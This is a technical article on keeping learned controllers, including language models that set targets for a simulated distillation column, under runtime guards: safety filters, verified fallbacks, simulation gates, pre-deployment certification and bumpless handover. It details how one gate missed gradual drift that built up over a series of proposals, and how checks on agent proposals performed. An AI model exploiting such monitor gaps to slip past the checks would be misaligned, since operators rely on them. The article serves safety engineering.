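A handover replaces all the learned controller's commands even if only one of them was dangerous. A safety filter changes as little as it can. According to *safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of benchmark tasks for robots, filters "minimally modify unsafe control inputs". If u_L is the learned command, a filter based on a barrier certificate solves

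minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ∇b(x)·f(x, u) + σ(b(x)) ≥ 0.

Suppose the column's level is 80% and the learned controller commands the outflow valve to 10% open. The valve has to be 40% open to hold the level steady, and each percentage point below that makes the level rise 0.025 points a minute faster. At 10%, the level would rise by 0.75 points a minute. The certificate from the earlier illustration allows only 0.5, so the filter opens the valve to 20% and doesn't change the steam or feed. At a level of 82.5%, the filter would require the valve to be at least 30% open, and at 85%, at least 40%.

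A predictive filter checks further ahead. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses a statistical model of the plant and relates the probability of staying safe to the accuracy of that model. Such a filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and after a large disturbance the problem may have no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery procedure that then guides the plant back to states where the original filter works.

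Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), who work on mobile robots, point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that filters can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands. In a plant, chattering wears out valves. A filter can also hide a bad controller. If it corrects the same valve every minute for a day, the column stays within its limits, but the learned controller is no longer effectively in charge. The guard should count its corrections and hand over when there are too many.

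Training a controller behind a filter that replaces dangerous commands can make the controller worse. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms. When the networks learned from the filter's replacement commands, the finished controllers proposed a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that were penalized for their own dangerous commands proposed none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. If training never includes the consequences of a bad command, the controller doesn't learn to avoid it. In process control, engineers should therefore record both the original and the corrected command, and train on both.

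### Who proves that the fallback is safe?

Apart from Black-Box Simplex, these designs rely on a verified fallback, and research papers often assume one exists. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, assumes a fallback is available and does not cover how to design it. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, criticise this assumption because the safety guarantee does not hold unless the fallback has been verified.

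Maderbacher and colleagues at Graz University of Technology built software that does the verification. It starts with a small set of states and computes everywhere the plant could go from there under the fallback. If the result contains no unsafe state and the plant never leaves it under the fallback, the software has proved a first recoverable region. Such regions are usually too small, because the computation overestimates where the plant can go. So whenever the complex controller proposes a command that would take the plant out of the region, the software tries to prove that the fallback could recover the plant from the new state too. If it succeeds, it adds that state to the region. If not, it can look for a short sequence of commands that would bring the plant back, and add that sequence to the fallback.

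One of its two test cases, a pair of connected water tanks, is close to process control. Neither tank may ever be filled above 0.8 m, and if the level in the second tank drops below 0.12 m, it must be back to 0.3 m within 30 time units. The fallback controller switches the inflow on and off. Three crude controllers took the place of a trained one. The first never added water, the second always added a lot, and the third acted at random. The guard kept the tanks within the rules with all three. With constant filling, though, it switched rapidly between that controller and the fallback while the tanks were nearly full, which would be bad for a real valve.

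In the other case, a simulated racing car, computing the first region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and each extension took less than a second. Repairing an incomplete fallback over ten simulated laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so the researchers recommend doing this in a simulator before deployment. Extensions of about a second would be fast enough for a column where the guard decides once a minute. It is less clear whether the proofs would remain possible on a plant with many more variables than the two tanks.

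### Slow plants, hidden disturbances and wrong models

Long delays are the most direct difficulty for process plants. With one decision a minute, a fallback that takes 12 minutes to act needs more than three times the margin of one that takes three. Delayed measurements also increase the margin needed. If an instrument reports a product's purity 15 minutes late, the guard has to allow for everything that could have happened in the meantime.

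Unmeasured disturbances are harder to allow for. Neural Simplex assumes that the controllers can read the full state of the system, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing it from past readings is prone to error. In a column, the liquid's composition differs from tray to tray, but most plants measure the temperature on only a few trays. A batch of heavier feed may send more liquid to the base than the engineers assumed when they chose r.

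Models also go out of date. Suppose the column's outflow valve has become stiff, so the fallback needs five minutes instead of three. If the guard still switches at 81%, the level could peak at 87%. The guard would give no sign of the error beforehand, because it rarely takes over and so gets little testing.

Supporters have a good reply for limits where a simple balance of what goes in and out sets the worst case, which is where the guard protects best. The level in the column cannot rise faster than liquid can enter the base, and pump and valve capacity puts a ceiling on that rate whatever happens on the trays. Engineers can therefore choose a safe r for a level, and often for a pressure, without an accurate model of the separation. They have no such simple ceiling for product purity, or for a reaction that releases heat faster as it gets hotter.

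### Hundreds of variables

The simulated Tennessee Eastman process has 52 measured variables and 12 that a controller can change. Dividing each measurement into ten intervals would give 10⁵² combinations, too many for any computer to check one by one. Methods that handle whole sets of states do much better, but in 2021 Mehmood and colleagues considered them intractable for large nonlinear systems. Damare and colleagues' certificates grew from 41 terms to 92 when their microgrid went from one energy source to three.

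Engineers can divide the plant and guard each unit separately, since few variables affect any one limit. But the fallbacks can then interfere with each other. If the fallback on one column opens its outflow valve, the next column receives more feed, possibly more than the worst case its own guard allows for. Proofs for the separate units together form a proof for the plant only if each includes a limit on how its unit's fallback may affect neighbouring units.

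When engineers can't obtain a proof, they can use statistical tests instead. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that a trained controller must pass before entering service. Engineers specify the conditions the controller must handle, including sensor noise, delays and drift. The software concentrates its simulations near the boundary between success and failure, estimates the risk, and recommends deploying the controller, rejecting it or abstaining. If the software abstains, PID or MPC runs the process.

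On the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated paper machine, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were still unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The guarantee also holds only on average, for controllers drawn from the same population as those used for calibration. A plant usually has a single controller that engineers have adjusted many times, and it may not belong to that population. The test would therefore be useful for screening controllers before they run under a guard, but it would be a weak replacement for the guard.

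### Start-ups

Most of these designs need a state in which the system can safely remain. A car, for example, can pull over and stop. Operators can often put a distillation column that is running normally into total reflux, where they close the feed and product valves and send all the condensed liquid back down the column. During start-up, the column may not yet have enough liquid or heat for this. A batch reactor can be harder to make safe, because once the ingredients are in, the reaction continues after the feed has stopped, and the reactor is safe only while its cooling works.

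Sha and colleagues' original procedure for installing new software has the same weakness. The new controller first runs with its output disconnected, and the system waits for that output to settle before switching over, but during a start-up little settles until the end.

One remedy is to divide the start-up into stages, each ending at a point where the plant can wait, and to prepare a different fallback for each stage. Jäger and colleagues' method for robots, which switches between several fallback controllers according to the situation, could be a model. Engineers would have to show that each fallback can reach the next waiting point or return to the last one. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) addresses the related task of improving performance with a learned controller while keeping the fallback's guarantee of reaching a goal. That guarantee would be useful in a start-up,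 but it does not ensure that temperatures and levels stay within their limits on the way. Until someone demonstrates such a staged guard, it is safer to start the plant with conventional sequences and bring in the learned controller afterwards.

### Trials on real process equipment

Published trials of a formally verified guard on real process equipment are hard to find. Apart from the 1995 pendulum, the case studies of Simplex and its variants described above are all simulations, and most concern vehicles, aircraft or electrical power. Miller and colleagues counted more than 200 papers on runtime assurance between 2020 and 2023, and the applications they list are mainly in aerospace. A company may have run a trial without publishing it. *DEPLOY-RL* starts from the observation that learned controllers rarely reach production in safety-critical processes at all.

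Google's data centres and the commercial cooling sites use less formal versions of this guard, returning to conventional rules when the learned controller fails or no permitted action remains. These cases show that a fallback is practical, and the cooling sites used theirs on alternate days. But the published accounts do not prove that the conventional rules could recover from every state in which they might have to take over. A late handover would also do less harm in a building, which might get a little too warm, than in a reactor.

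A plant could gather much of the missing evidence without a learned controller. On the example column, engineers could let the level rise to 60% under supervision, switch to the fallback and time how long the rise continues. Repeating this at different feed rates, and again after the valves have aged, would replace the assumed three minutes with a measured value. If the longest result were six minutes, the engineers would know they had to lower the switching level from 81% to 78% before putting a learned controller in charge.

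## Where learned controllers outperform conventional ones, and what checking them costs

How much authority a learned controller should have depends partly on how often it would outperform the controller it replaces. ENEOS Materials avoided the comparison by choosing a column that nobody had managed to automate. Where a good conventional controller is already in use, engineers have to test both under the same conditions, and which one does better may vary across the plant's operating range. Rosenthal's 2026 study of a simulated distillation column is an unusually detailed test of this kind.

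### One column and four controllers

The 40-stage column is meant to deliver a top product with 99% of the lighter component and a bottom product with 1%. Rosenthal ran the column with PID loops alone, with linear MPC alone, with a language model that set purity targets for the MPC every five minutes, and with the same language model behind a gate. The level loops and disturbances were the same in all four cases. A linear MPC assumes that the column responds in fixed proportion to each valve move, which is roughly true near one operating point and less true further away.

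The study scores each controller by its integrated absolute error,

IAE = ∫ |y(t) − yₛ| dt,

where y is the measured value and yₛ its target. If the base of the example column is 1 °C off target for ten minutes and then 0.5 °C off for another 20, the IAE is 20 degree-minutes. In Rosenthal's study the unit is mole fraction times minutes, so a top product at 0.98 instead of 0.99 for an hour adds 0.6. The measure does not distinguish a large, brief error from a small, long one, so it is a guide to product quality and a poor guide to danger.

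The controller had two tasks. In target acquisition, the column started away from its purity targets with the valves at their usual settings, and the controller had to bring it to those targets. In disturbance rejection, the column started on target and the controller had to keep it there. Rosenthal tested both tasks at 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition, with feed rates from 80% to 120% of normal. Each combination had five scenarios: the feed rate rose or fell by 20%, the feed composition rose or fell by 10%, or neither changed. The language model had ten one-hour runs of each scenario at each combination, for a total of 1,600 runs across both tasks.

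### Reaching a target and holding one

The language model's error was 0.35 times the MPC's in target acquisition (upper confidence limit 0.36) and 10.2 times the MPC's in disturbance rejection (upper limit 16.0). Both ratios compare 95th-percentile errors, which only one run in 20 exceeds, so they describe bad runs rather than typical ones.

Rosenthal attributes the win to the MPC's linear model being wrong far from the usual operating point, where its valve moves do not have the predicted effect and a supervisor can help by choosing better intermediate targets. The MPC was also a compromise, because no single setting did well both near the usual operating point and far from it, even when Rosenthal varied the penalty on valve moves by a factor of up to 1,000.

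The language model's advantage over the MPC is less impressive in absolute terms. The 95th-percentile errors were about 59 for the language model and 162 for the MPC. Even if the error accumulated over all five hour-long scenarios, 59 means an average deviation of about 0.2 in mole fraction, so in these bad runs the language model still missed the target badly, though by less than the MPC. About 416 of its 800 target runs failed outright. If failed runs count for nothing, as in Rosenthal's later gate tests, the ratio of 0.35 describes only the easier half of the task.

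A second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, confirmed the weakness in disturbance runs but not the strength in target runs. It finished 653 of 800 disturbance runs, with 1.7 to 2 times the MPC's error. It finished only 33 of 800 target runs, with about a third of the MPC's error, but Rosenthal does not treat so few completed runs as confirmation. Two other models could not keep to the required output format in any trial run.

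The table shows the disturbance rejection error for each disturbance at the normal operating point. Where a language model was involved, the figure is the median of ten runs.

| Disturbance | PID alone | MPC alone | Language model above MPC | Language model above PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rate up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| Feed rate down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
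| Feed composition up 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Feed composition down 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

The PID loops performed about two to eight times worse with the language model choosing their setpoints than with fixed setpoints, so a plant without MPC should not expect a language model to be a cheap substitute for it. The language model set-up beat MPC only when the feed composition rose. In that scenario the model kept proposing the original targets, so a supervisor that did nothing would have got the same score. The gain must come from some other difference between the set-ups, perhaps the MPC's settings.

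When the task is to hold a target, a controller that can only change the target can help little and can easily do harm. The one-line change to the prompt supports this reading. With it, every run at the worst operating point kept the original targets for all twelve decisions, and the median error after a rise in feed rate fell from 6.40 to 0.126. The original prompt was therefore partly responsible for the tenfold deficit, but the new prompt reduced the error because the language model left the targets unchanged.

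This result is consistent with the cooling trials, where the learned controller saved energy in steady running. In those trials, the controller had to find the best targets as the weather and the load changed, whereas Rosenthal's language model received the correct targets at the start. A test of one task is therefore weak evidence about the other, even on the same equipment.

### Stronger conventional opponents

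Rosenthal did not include a nonlinear MPC or one that changes its settings with the operating point, and either might have matched or beaten the learned controller in target acquisition. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) explains that nonlinear control can handle a wider operating range than linear control when a process is strongly nonlinear.

MPC outperformed reinforcement learning in two other simulation studies. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), nonlinear MPC finished batches faster on average than all three reinforcement-learning agents. The MPC had an exact model of the process, which no plant has, so its result is better seen as an estimate of the best possible performance. In *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control*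 (2025), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning never approached the performance the MPC had before any training.

A learned controller can also be useful because it is fast. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a neural network that copies an MPC designed to tolerate disturbances. In tests, the network followed nearly the same trajectories as the MPC and broke no limits, while cutting the average computing time from 20.7 to 0.59 milliseconds. That speedup does not matter on a distillation column that receives a new target every few minutes, but it might on a compressor, or on cheap hardware with a much larger model.

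### Simulating each proposal before it takes effect

Rosenthal's gate is similar to Simplex but works on targets instead of valve positions. Whenever the language model proposes targets, the gate copies the simulated column's full state, applies the proposal to the copy and runs it 30 minutes ahead with the feed held at its current value. It checks the result against nine limits, which cover the purity of both products, the liquid held in the condenser and reboiler, the range of the actuators, and whether the compositions and flows are physically possible. If the simulation breaks a limit, the gate keeps the last targets it accepted. If it has not accepted any yet, the run ends.

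The gate was most useful when the feed rate was already 20% above normal and then rose by another 20%. Without the gate, the language model abandoned the purity specification in six of ten runs under these conditions. As the bottom product drifted off target, the model treated the drifted value as the new target and passed it to the MPC. The column then drifted further, and the model relaxed the target again. In one such run, the lighter component reached 69% of the bottom product instead of 1%. With the gate, the 95th-percentile error fell from 11.5 to 0.77. Averaged over an hour, the deviation fell from about 0.19 to 0.013.

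But the gate let the drift begin. Each early proposal was to keep the column roughly where it was, and a simulation of that proposal stayed within all nine limits for 30 minutes. The danger came from the series of proposals, which the gate never simulated. By the time it blocked one, the last accepted target had drifted too, so the gate held the column at a poor target instead of returning it to the right one. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to within 0.001 of the specification by the end of the hour.

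A simple range limit would complement the simulation. On the example column, the learned controller may not set the temperature target below 108 °C. If it kept lowering the target to follow a falling temperature, it would reach that limit after four half-degree steps, even if each step looked harmless. The range is measured from a fixed point, so it does not drift with the plant.

### A target on the limit

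The gate also blocked many proposals unnecessarily. In the larger test, Rosenthal made 200 gated runs at four operating points, and the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of these blocks, 318 replaced a changed target, and 221 had no effect because the gate replaced the original specification with itself. The other 51 came at the first decision and ended the run because there was no accepted target to fall back on.

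The upper limit on the top product's purity accounts for 534 of the 590 blocks. This limit was 0.99, the same as the target. When the MPC corrected a disturbance, the purity often settled between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above the target, which was enough to break the limit in the simulation.

At one operating point, with the feed rate 20% below normal, the column overshot the limit in the first six seconds of the simulation. The language model had proposed exactly the right targets, but the gate rejected them, and all 50 runs ended at the first decision. Without a gate, the model had performed well there. The gate therefore made the model unusable at the off-normal operating point where it had performed best, and only contained its errors at the worst points.

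The simplest remedy is to set the target inside the limit by more than the usual overshoot, for example at 0.989. Rosenthal ranks this first among the possible changes but has not tested it. A warning would also be more appropriate than a block at this limit, because a top product that is slightly too pure wastes some steam but endangers nobody. Plants often run close to a limit because doing so is profitable, so other gates will probably have the same problem.

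Rosenthal had predicted that the gate would rarely intervene at the normal operating point, but it blocked 330 of 600 proposals there. The blocks helped in some of those scenarios because they undid harmful changes. When the feed rate fell, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. A plant could get the same benefit by switching the language model off.

### The time a check takes

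Simulating each proposal also takes time. Vyas and Mercangöz tested language-model agents on a reactor and distillation plant in 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant when no agent intervened. They compared five ways of checking the agents' proposals. The first checked only whether the command was valid. The second used another call to the same language model to judge the proposal. The third simulated the next 30 minutes. The fourth used written rules to check the evidence, the hazard, the agent's authority and the operating procedure, and the fifth combined those rules with a simulation. The table gives the results for two models.

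| Check | GPT-5 nano: plant stops | GPT-5 nano: seconds per decision | Llama 3.2 3B: plant stops | Llama 3.2 3B: seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 | 13 | 138 |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 20 | 15 | 164 |
| 30-minute simulation | 7 | 118 | 12 | 109 |
| Written rules | 5 | 28 | 7 | 90 |
| Rules and simulation | 7 | 99 | 9 | 191 |

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The fall from 13 stops to 7 for the small Llama model is less likely to be chance, but the rules also required that model to fill in a structured record, which may have helped it choose better actions. None of the checks was best for every model. With Qwen3 8B, the written rules led to eight stops, compared with seven without a check.

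Checks made more difference when the agent could act every five minutes. At that interval, GPT-5 nano stopped the plant nine times without a check, 11 times with a language model as judge, five times with the simulation and five with the rules. In one scenario, the vessel that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered its level setpoint. The plant tripped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 without any action. The simulation would have exposed that mistake, because its forecast also shows the level falling.

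Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agents computed their decisions, so delays did no harm. A real plant would keep running. If the outflow valve of the example column stuck shut and an agent started work when the level alarm sounded at 80%, a decision that took 118 seconds would arrive when the level was at 82%. Mistral 7B, which ran on the researchers' own hardware, needed 405 seconds with the simulation check, and by then the level would be almost 87%, above the operating limit. A simulation check can therefore be fast enough for routine target changes but too slow for faults.

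In four scenarios the condenser lost its cooling, and a search through the permitted actions found no single action that would keep the plant within its limits. A better controller or a faster check would not help in conditions like these, so a learned controller's scope should exclude them unless engineers give it more useful actions.

### Testing a whole controller before it runs

A plant can avoid some of this delay by testing the controller thoroughly beforehand. DEPLOY-RL, the test by Jang and colleagues, looks for the boundary between the conditions a controller can handle and those in which it fails. For each set of conditions x, a simulation gives the controller a score:

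f(x) = 1 − (0.5·v + 0.3·c + 0.2·t/H)

Here v is the rate at which the controller breaks limits, c measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, t is the recovery time and H is the length of the simulation. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. If v is 0.1, c is 0.3 and recovery takes a fifth of the simulation, the score is 0.82 and the controller passes, although it broke limits 10% of the time. That may be acceptable for paper moisture, one of the test cases, but not for the column's 85% level limit. A plant using this test would have to treat hard limits separately.

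Testing every combination of conditions would waste most of the simulations on cases that are clearly safe or clearly hopeless. DEPLOY-RL fits a statistical model to the scores so far and runs the next simulation where

a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + β·σ(x) + γ·w(x)

is largest. The first term favours conditions whose predicted score μ is close to the pass mark, the second those where the prediction is uncertain, and the third those that the plant is likely to meet in service. β and γ set the balance. This search needed 152 simulations per controller on average, compared with 185 to 320 for other methods.

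A neural network then estimates the controller's risk from the results and adds a margin based on the network's errors on other controllers. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and the acceptable risk is 5%. If the estimated risk is 2%, the total is 3% and the controller may run. If the estimate is 4.5%, the total is 5.5%, so the software abstains and PID or MPC runs the process. If the estimate is 8%, the software rejects the controller.

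The method reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers. Jang and colleagues measured an unsafe approval rate of 4.4%, but the method formally guarantees only that the chance of approving an unsafe controller stays below 10%. This guarantee also depends on the test conditions resembling those in service. Unsafe approvals rose to 7.2% when the conditions differed by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the rate at a 30% difference to 9.2%.

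The figure of 152 simulations leaves out most of the work. To set the margin, Jang and colleagues trained 500 other controllers, and they recommend at least 500 simulations to establish whether each is safe, or at least 250,000 in total. This was practical because their simulators are fast. With a detailed plant simulator that takes a minute per run, 250,000 simulations would take about six months on one processor.

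The fallback was also less safe than its role suggests. By the same measure, 11.2% of robust MPC controllers, the type used as the fallback, were unsafe, as were 22.3% of PID controllers. Abstaining therefore switches the plant to a controller that is easier to understand but may well perform worse with noisy or drifting sensors. Engineers should run the same tests on the fallback before relying on it.

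### Correcting a controller trained on old records

Testing can also lead engineers to improve a weak controller instead of restricting it. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained controllers entirely on past records, then corrected each action the controllers took during operation. They tested this on a simulated polymer reactor that releases heat, during a start-up and two changes of product grade. The controllers adjusted the coolant temperature and the flow of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The records came from PI controllers with randomly chosen settings, 100 for each scenario.

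The correction uses a second neural network, which predicts the cost of an action as the resulting distance from the targets. Its structure forces the predicted cost to be convex in the action, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. At each step, the software moves the proposed action a little way downhill:

a_new = a − η·∇ĉ(s, a)

Here ĉ is the predicted cost in state s, ∇ĉ is its slope, and η is the step size. Suppose the predicted cost on the example column is ½(a − 46)² when the steam valve is a% open, and the controller proposes 40%. The slope at 40% is −6, so with η = 0.3 the correction raises the valve opening to 41.8%.

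An ordinary neural network predicted the cost more accurately than the convex one, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20. Yet the convex network gave better control because its slopes were steadier. The two networks' recommended changes to the coolant temperature were often in opposite directions. Engineers choosing a model for such a correction should therefore test its control performance as well as its predictions.

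Durkin and colleagues scored each run on a scale where 0 is the worst PI run in the records and 100 is the best. A controller trained only to imitate the records averaged 39.5, and the correction raised this to 71.3. A controller trained by offline reinforcement learning, which favours the more successful actions in the records, averaged 92.0, and the correction raised this only to 92.3. In the start-up, the correction lowered the second controller's average from 98.6 to 96.7 but raised its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1. For a reactor that can overheat, the improvement in the worst run probably justifies the lower average.

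All the learned controllers except the uncorrected imitation controller clearly beat the average PI run, which scored 44.5. But the best PI run scores 100 by definition, so an engineer who picked the best of the 100 settings for each scenario might have matched or beaten the learned controllers. Conventional methods can also do well at grade changes. Durkin and colleagues cite a polyethylene producer that used MPC and real-time optimisation to shorten them by 25% to 50%.

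The correction is more a tuning aid than a safety barrier, despite the paper's title. It reduces the predicted distance from the target but does not check whether the reactor will overheat. The more aggressive corrections caused some overshoot early in the run with the imitation controller. A plant would still need a gate with a temperature limit.

### Setting the scope from test results

For developers of self-driving cars, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) stresses that tests must cover all the essential situations in that domain. A process plant can also use the tests to decide how large the domain should be. DEPLOY-RL evaluates a controller as a whole, but its search would also work over feed rates and compositions, and the plant could then allow the learned controller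 to operate only within the boundary the search found.

The next table illustrates this for the example column with invented results. The learned controller qualifies only where every run finishes and the upper confidence limit of its error is no more than half that of conventional control, the threshold Rosenthal used for a strong result.

| Task and feed rate | Error relative to conventional control (upper limit) | Runs finished | Who sets the target |
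|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 110 °C, feed 90–110% of normal | 1.8 (2.4) | 300 of 300 | Conventional control |
| Move to a new temperature, feed 90–110% | 0.4 (0.5) | 300 of 300 | Learned controller |
| Move to a new temperature, feed 110–120% | 0.3 (0.4) | 264 of 300 | Conventional control |
| Any task, feed below 90% | Not tested | None | Conventional control |

The learned controller does best at high feed rates, but it fails in 12% of runs there, so it is not given control. At 95% confidence, 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1%, while 10 such runs, the number Rosenthal made of each scenario, are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. Engineers should also set the thresholds before they see the results, as Rosenthal did, and confirm the chosen regions with new runs. If they only pick the operating points, out of 16, where the learned controller did better,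 some of those results will be due to luck.

Rosenthal proposes a similar division for the simulated column. MPC would run it by default, and the language model would take over the targets only when the column is far from its usual operating point, with the gate checking every proposal. Nobody has tested this combination yet. The example column's first set of rules took the usual, opposite precaution and allowed the learned controller to act only in steady running, where its behaviour is easiest to predict. If the controller's main advantage lies far from normal operation, that rule keeps it safe but prevents most of its benefit.

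Simulations cannot settle this, because they are least reliable in the same unusual conditions. In the studies by Rosenthal and by Vyas and Mercangöz, the check used an exact copy of the simulated plant, so only future disturbances could make its forecasts wrong. A real plant's simulator and analysers will rarely agree to within 0.0006 in purity, so a gate like Rosenthal's would admit or block many proposals more or less at random. Vyas and Mercangöz's model also leaves out flooding, in which liquid backs up over the trays of a column, so an agent could pass every test on the model and still flood a real column.

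Controllers trained in simulation can perform drastically worse outside it. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), agents trained in simulation scored about 11.6 in the simulator and less than 0.03 on a physical test platform, on a scale where 1 is human performance. That platform is not a process plant, and the controller at Yokkaichi did work on a real column after training in a simulator. But Yokkaichi's engineers built their simulator for that one column and then spent months comparing the controller's proposals with the plant.

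Other plants can do the same by letting the learned controller propose targets that nobody carries out, as Jang and colleagues also recommend. This gives plenty of evidence about normal running but very little about upsets, because they are rare. Planned changes of product or throughput are a better place to start. They move the column from its usual operating point on a known date, when operators are already watching closely, and records of earlier changes provide a fair comparison.

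## Switching between a learned controller and its fallback

A learned controller that runs only during changes of product or throughput has to take over the plant each time and give it back afterwards. A guard must also be able to take control away from it at any moment. A planned handover should leave the valves where they are, but in an emergency they may have to move at once.

### A jump in the outflow valve

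Suppose a learned controller moves the outflow valve of the example column directly, with the PI level controller as its fallback. More liquid than usual is reaching the base, and the learned controller keeps the level steady at 51.5% by holding the valve 62% open.

The PI controller has a gain K of −2. The level is 1.5 points above its setpoint, so the error e is −1.5 and the proportional term is +3 points. The integral term I, which here includes the valve's resting position, still has the value of 45% from the moment the learned controller took over. If an operator switches to the PI controller now, its output is

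v = K·e + I = 3 + 45 = 48%.

The valve closes by 14 points. The level starts to rise at 0.35 points a minute and peaks at about 54% roughly 15 minutes later. That is harmless on this column, but a jump of the same size in a hot reactor's coolant valve might not be.

The remedy is to reset the integral term just before the switch:

I = u − K·e = 62 − 3 = 59%,

where u is the actual valve position. The PI controller's output is then 59 + 3 = 62%, and the valve stays where it is. *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on PID controllers, defines bumpless transfer in this way: the two outputs must coincide at the time of switching.

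Even if the PI controller keeps running in the background, switching to it can move the valve abruptly. Integral action works only if the controller's output moves the valve, because the error then shrinks and the integral term settles. While the learned controller holds the level at 51.5%, the PI controller's integral term grows by 0.3 points a minute without affecting the error. After three hours it has risen from 45% to 99%, and switching over would suddenly open the valve fully.

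### Tracking the real valve position

Engineers can keep the integral term aligned by adding a correction that pulls the waiting controller's output towards the real valve position:

dI/dt = (K/Ti)·e + (1/Tt)·(u − v)

The first term is ordinary integral action. The second is proportional to the gap between the valve position u and the controller's own output v, and the tracking time Tt sets how fast the gap closes. With Tt at one minute, the 14-point gap on the column shrinks to less than 0.3 points within five minutes.

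The gap between v and u does not close completely, because the first term stays nonzero while the level is off target. In this example, v settles 0.3 points above u. Åström and Murray (2020) point out in *Feedback Systems* that tracking is exact only when the integral term's own input is zero. A shorter tracking time narrows the gap but lets measurement noise disturb the integral term. Some controllers calculate the exact value instead. According to Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, the company's PID instruction uses the manual output to calculate the integral term it needs. If the controller has no integral action, the instruction adjusts a fixed bias.

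The same equation prevents windup. If the PI controller's output is 120% when the valve can open only to 100%, u − v is −20 and the correction reduces the integral term. In Åström and Murray's simulation of a car whose cruise control reaches full throttle on a steep hill, the correction removes the overshoot that windup would otherwise cause. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, a set of Spanish lecture slides, treats a valve at its limit and a controller on standby as two cases of the same problem, in which the controller's output differs from the valve position.

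Alternatively, both controllers can calculate changes in valve position, which one shared integrator adds up. Switching then affects only which controller supplies the next change. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) tested this with a PI controller and a more elaborate conventional one. Transfers were smooth in steady conditions and during a disturbance. A learned policy that chooses changes in valve position instead of positions would fit the same scheme.

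Changing the tuning can also cause a bump, which matters when a learned system adjusts the gains of a running loop. If the column's gain changes from −2 to −4 while the level is at 51.5%, the proportional term jumps from 3 points to 6, so the software has to lower the integral term from 59% to 56% at the same moment to keep the valve still.

### Emergencies and smooth starts

Bumpless transfer preserves the last valve position, even if that position is the reason for the handover. Suppose the learned controller has wrongly closed the outflow valve to 10% and the guard takes over at a level of 81%. The guard then starts with the valve at 10%, although at normal inflow the valve needs to be 40% open to stop the level from rising.

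A PI controller that starts smoothly from 10% opens the valve by seven or eight percentage points a minute and takes about four minutes to reach 40%. The guard's switching level allowed only three minutes for the whole recovery. If the PI controller starts with its integral term at the normal 40%, the proportional term adds 62 points and the valve opens fully at its maximum speed.

When the guard forces a switch to the fallback, it should load a known safe value into the integral term, while planned handovers use tracking. Engineers also need to measure how long the fallback takes, starting from the valve positions the learned controller could leave behind. A test that always starts from a normal position will make the fallback look faster than it is.

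### What starts a handover

The operator should always be able to take control without giving a reason. The DCS should also start a handover when the learned controller stops responding, a sensor it needs fails, the process reaches a limit, or the measurements no longer resemble the training data.

The learned controller sends the DCS a heartbeat, usually a counter that increases at regular intervals. If a crash or a broken link stops the counter from updating, a watchdog timer in the DCS hands control to the fallback. If the heartbeat arrives every 10 seconds and the network loses one message in a thousand at random, a watchdog that reacts to a single missing message would cause a needless handover about every three hours, while one that waits for three in a row would cause one about every 300 years. Real network faults often last longer than one message, so needless handovers would be more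 frequent than the second figure suggests. The extra wait does little harm, because the level rises by only half a point in 30 seconds even with the outflow stopped.

The heartbeat counter should increase only when the policy completes a calculation. If a separate program updates it, the heartbeat can continue after the policy has frozen. A heartbeat also doesn't show whether the policy's commands are good, so the process limits still need their own checks.

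Unfamiliar data is the hardest trigger to define. Comparing each measurement with its range in the training data is simple, but misses unusual combinations. The column's steam flow and base temperature might each be within range even though the temperature is far too low for that much steam. A model of how the measurements usually move together can detect this. Its threshold needs testing on plant records, because if it is too sensitive, the plant will switch to the fallback during harmless changes in the weather.

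### Control modes and mode shedding

PID blocks in a DCS already have modes for commands from an outside computer. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for a widely used family of networked instruments, defines the main ones as follows.

| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the valve command |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (Man) | Not used | Operator |
| Automatic (Auto) | Operator | PID calculation |
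| Cascade (Cas) | Another control block | PID calculation |
| Remote cascade (RCas) | Outside computer | PID calculation |
| Remote output (ROut) | Not used | Outside computer |

A learned controller would use RCas if it chose the column's temperature target and ROut if it moved the outflow valve. Two further modes apply when the block's own calculation cannot reach the valve. In local override, the output follows a separate tracking signal. In initialisation manual, it follows a value that the next block sends back, so that the loop can start smoothly when the path reopens.

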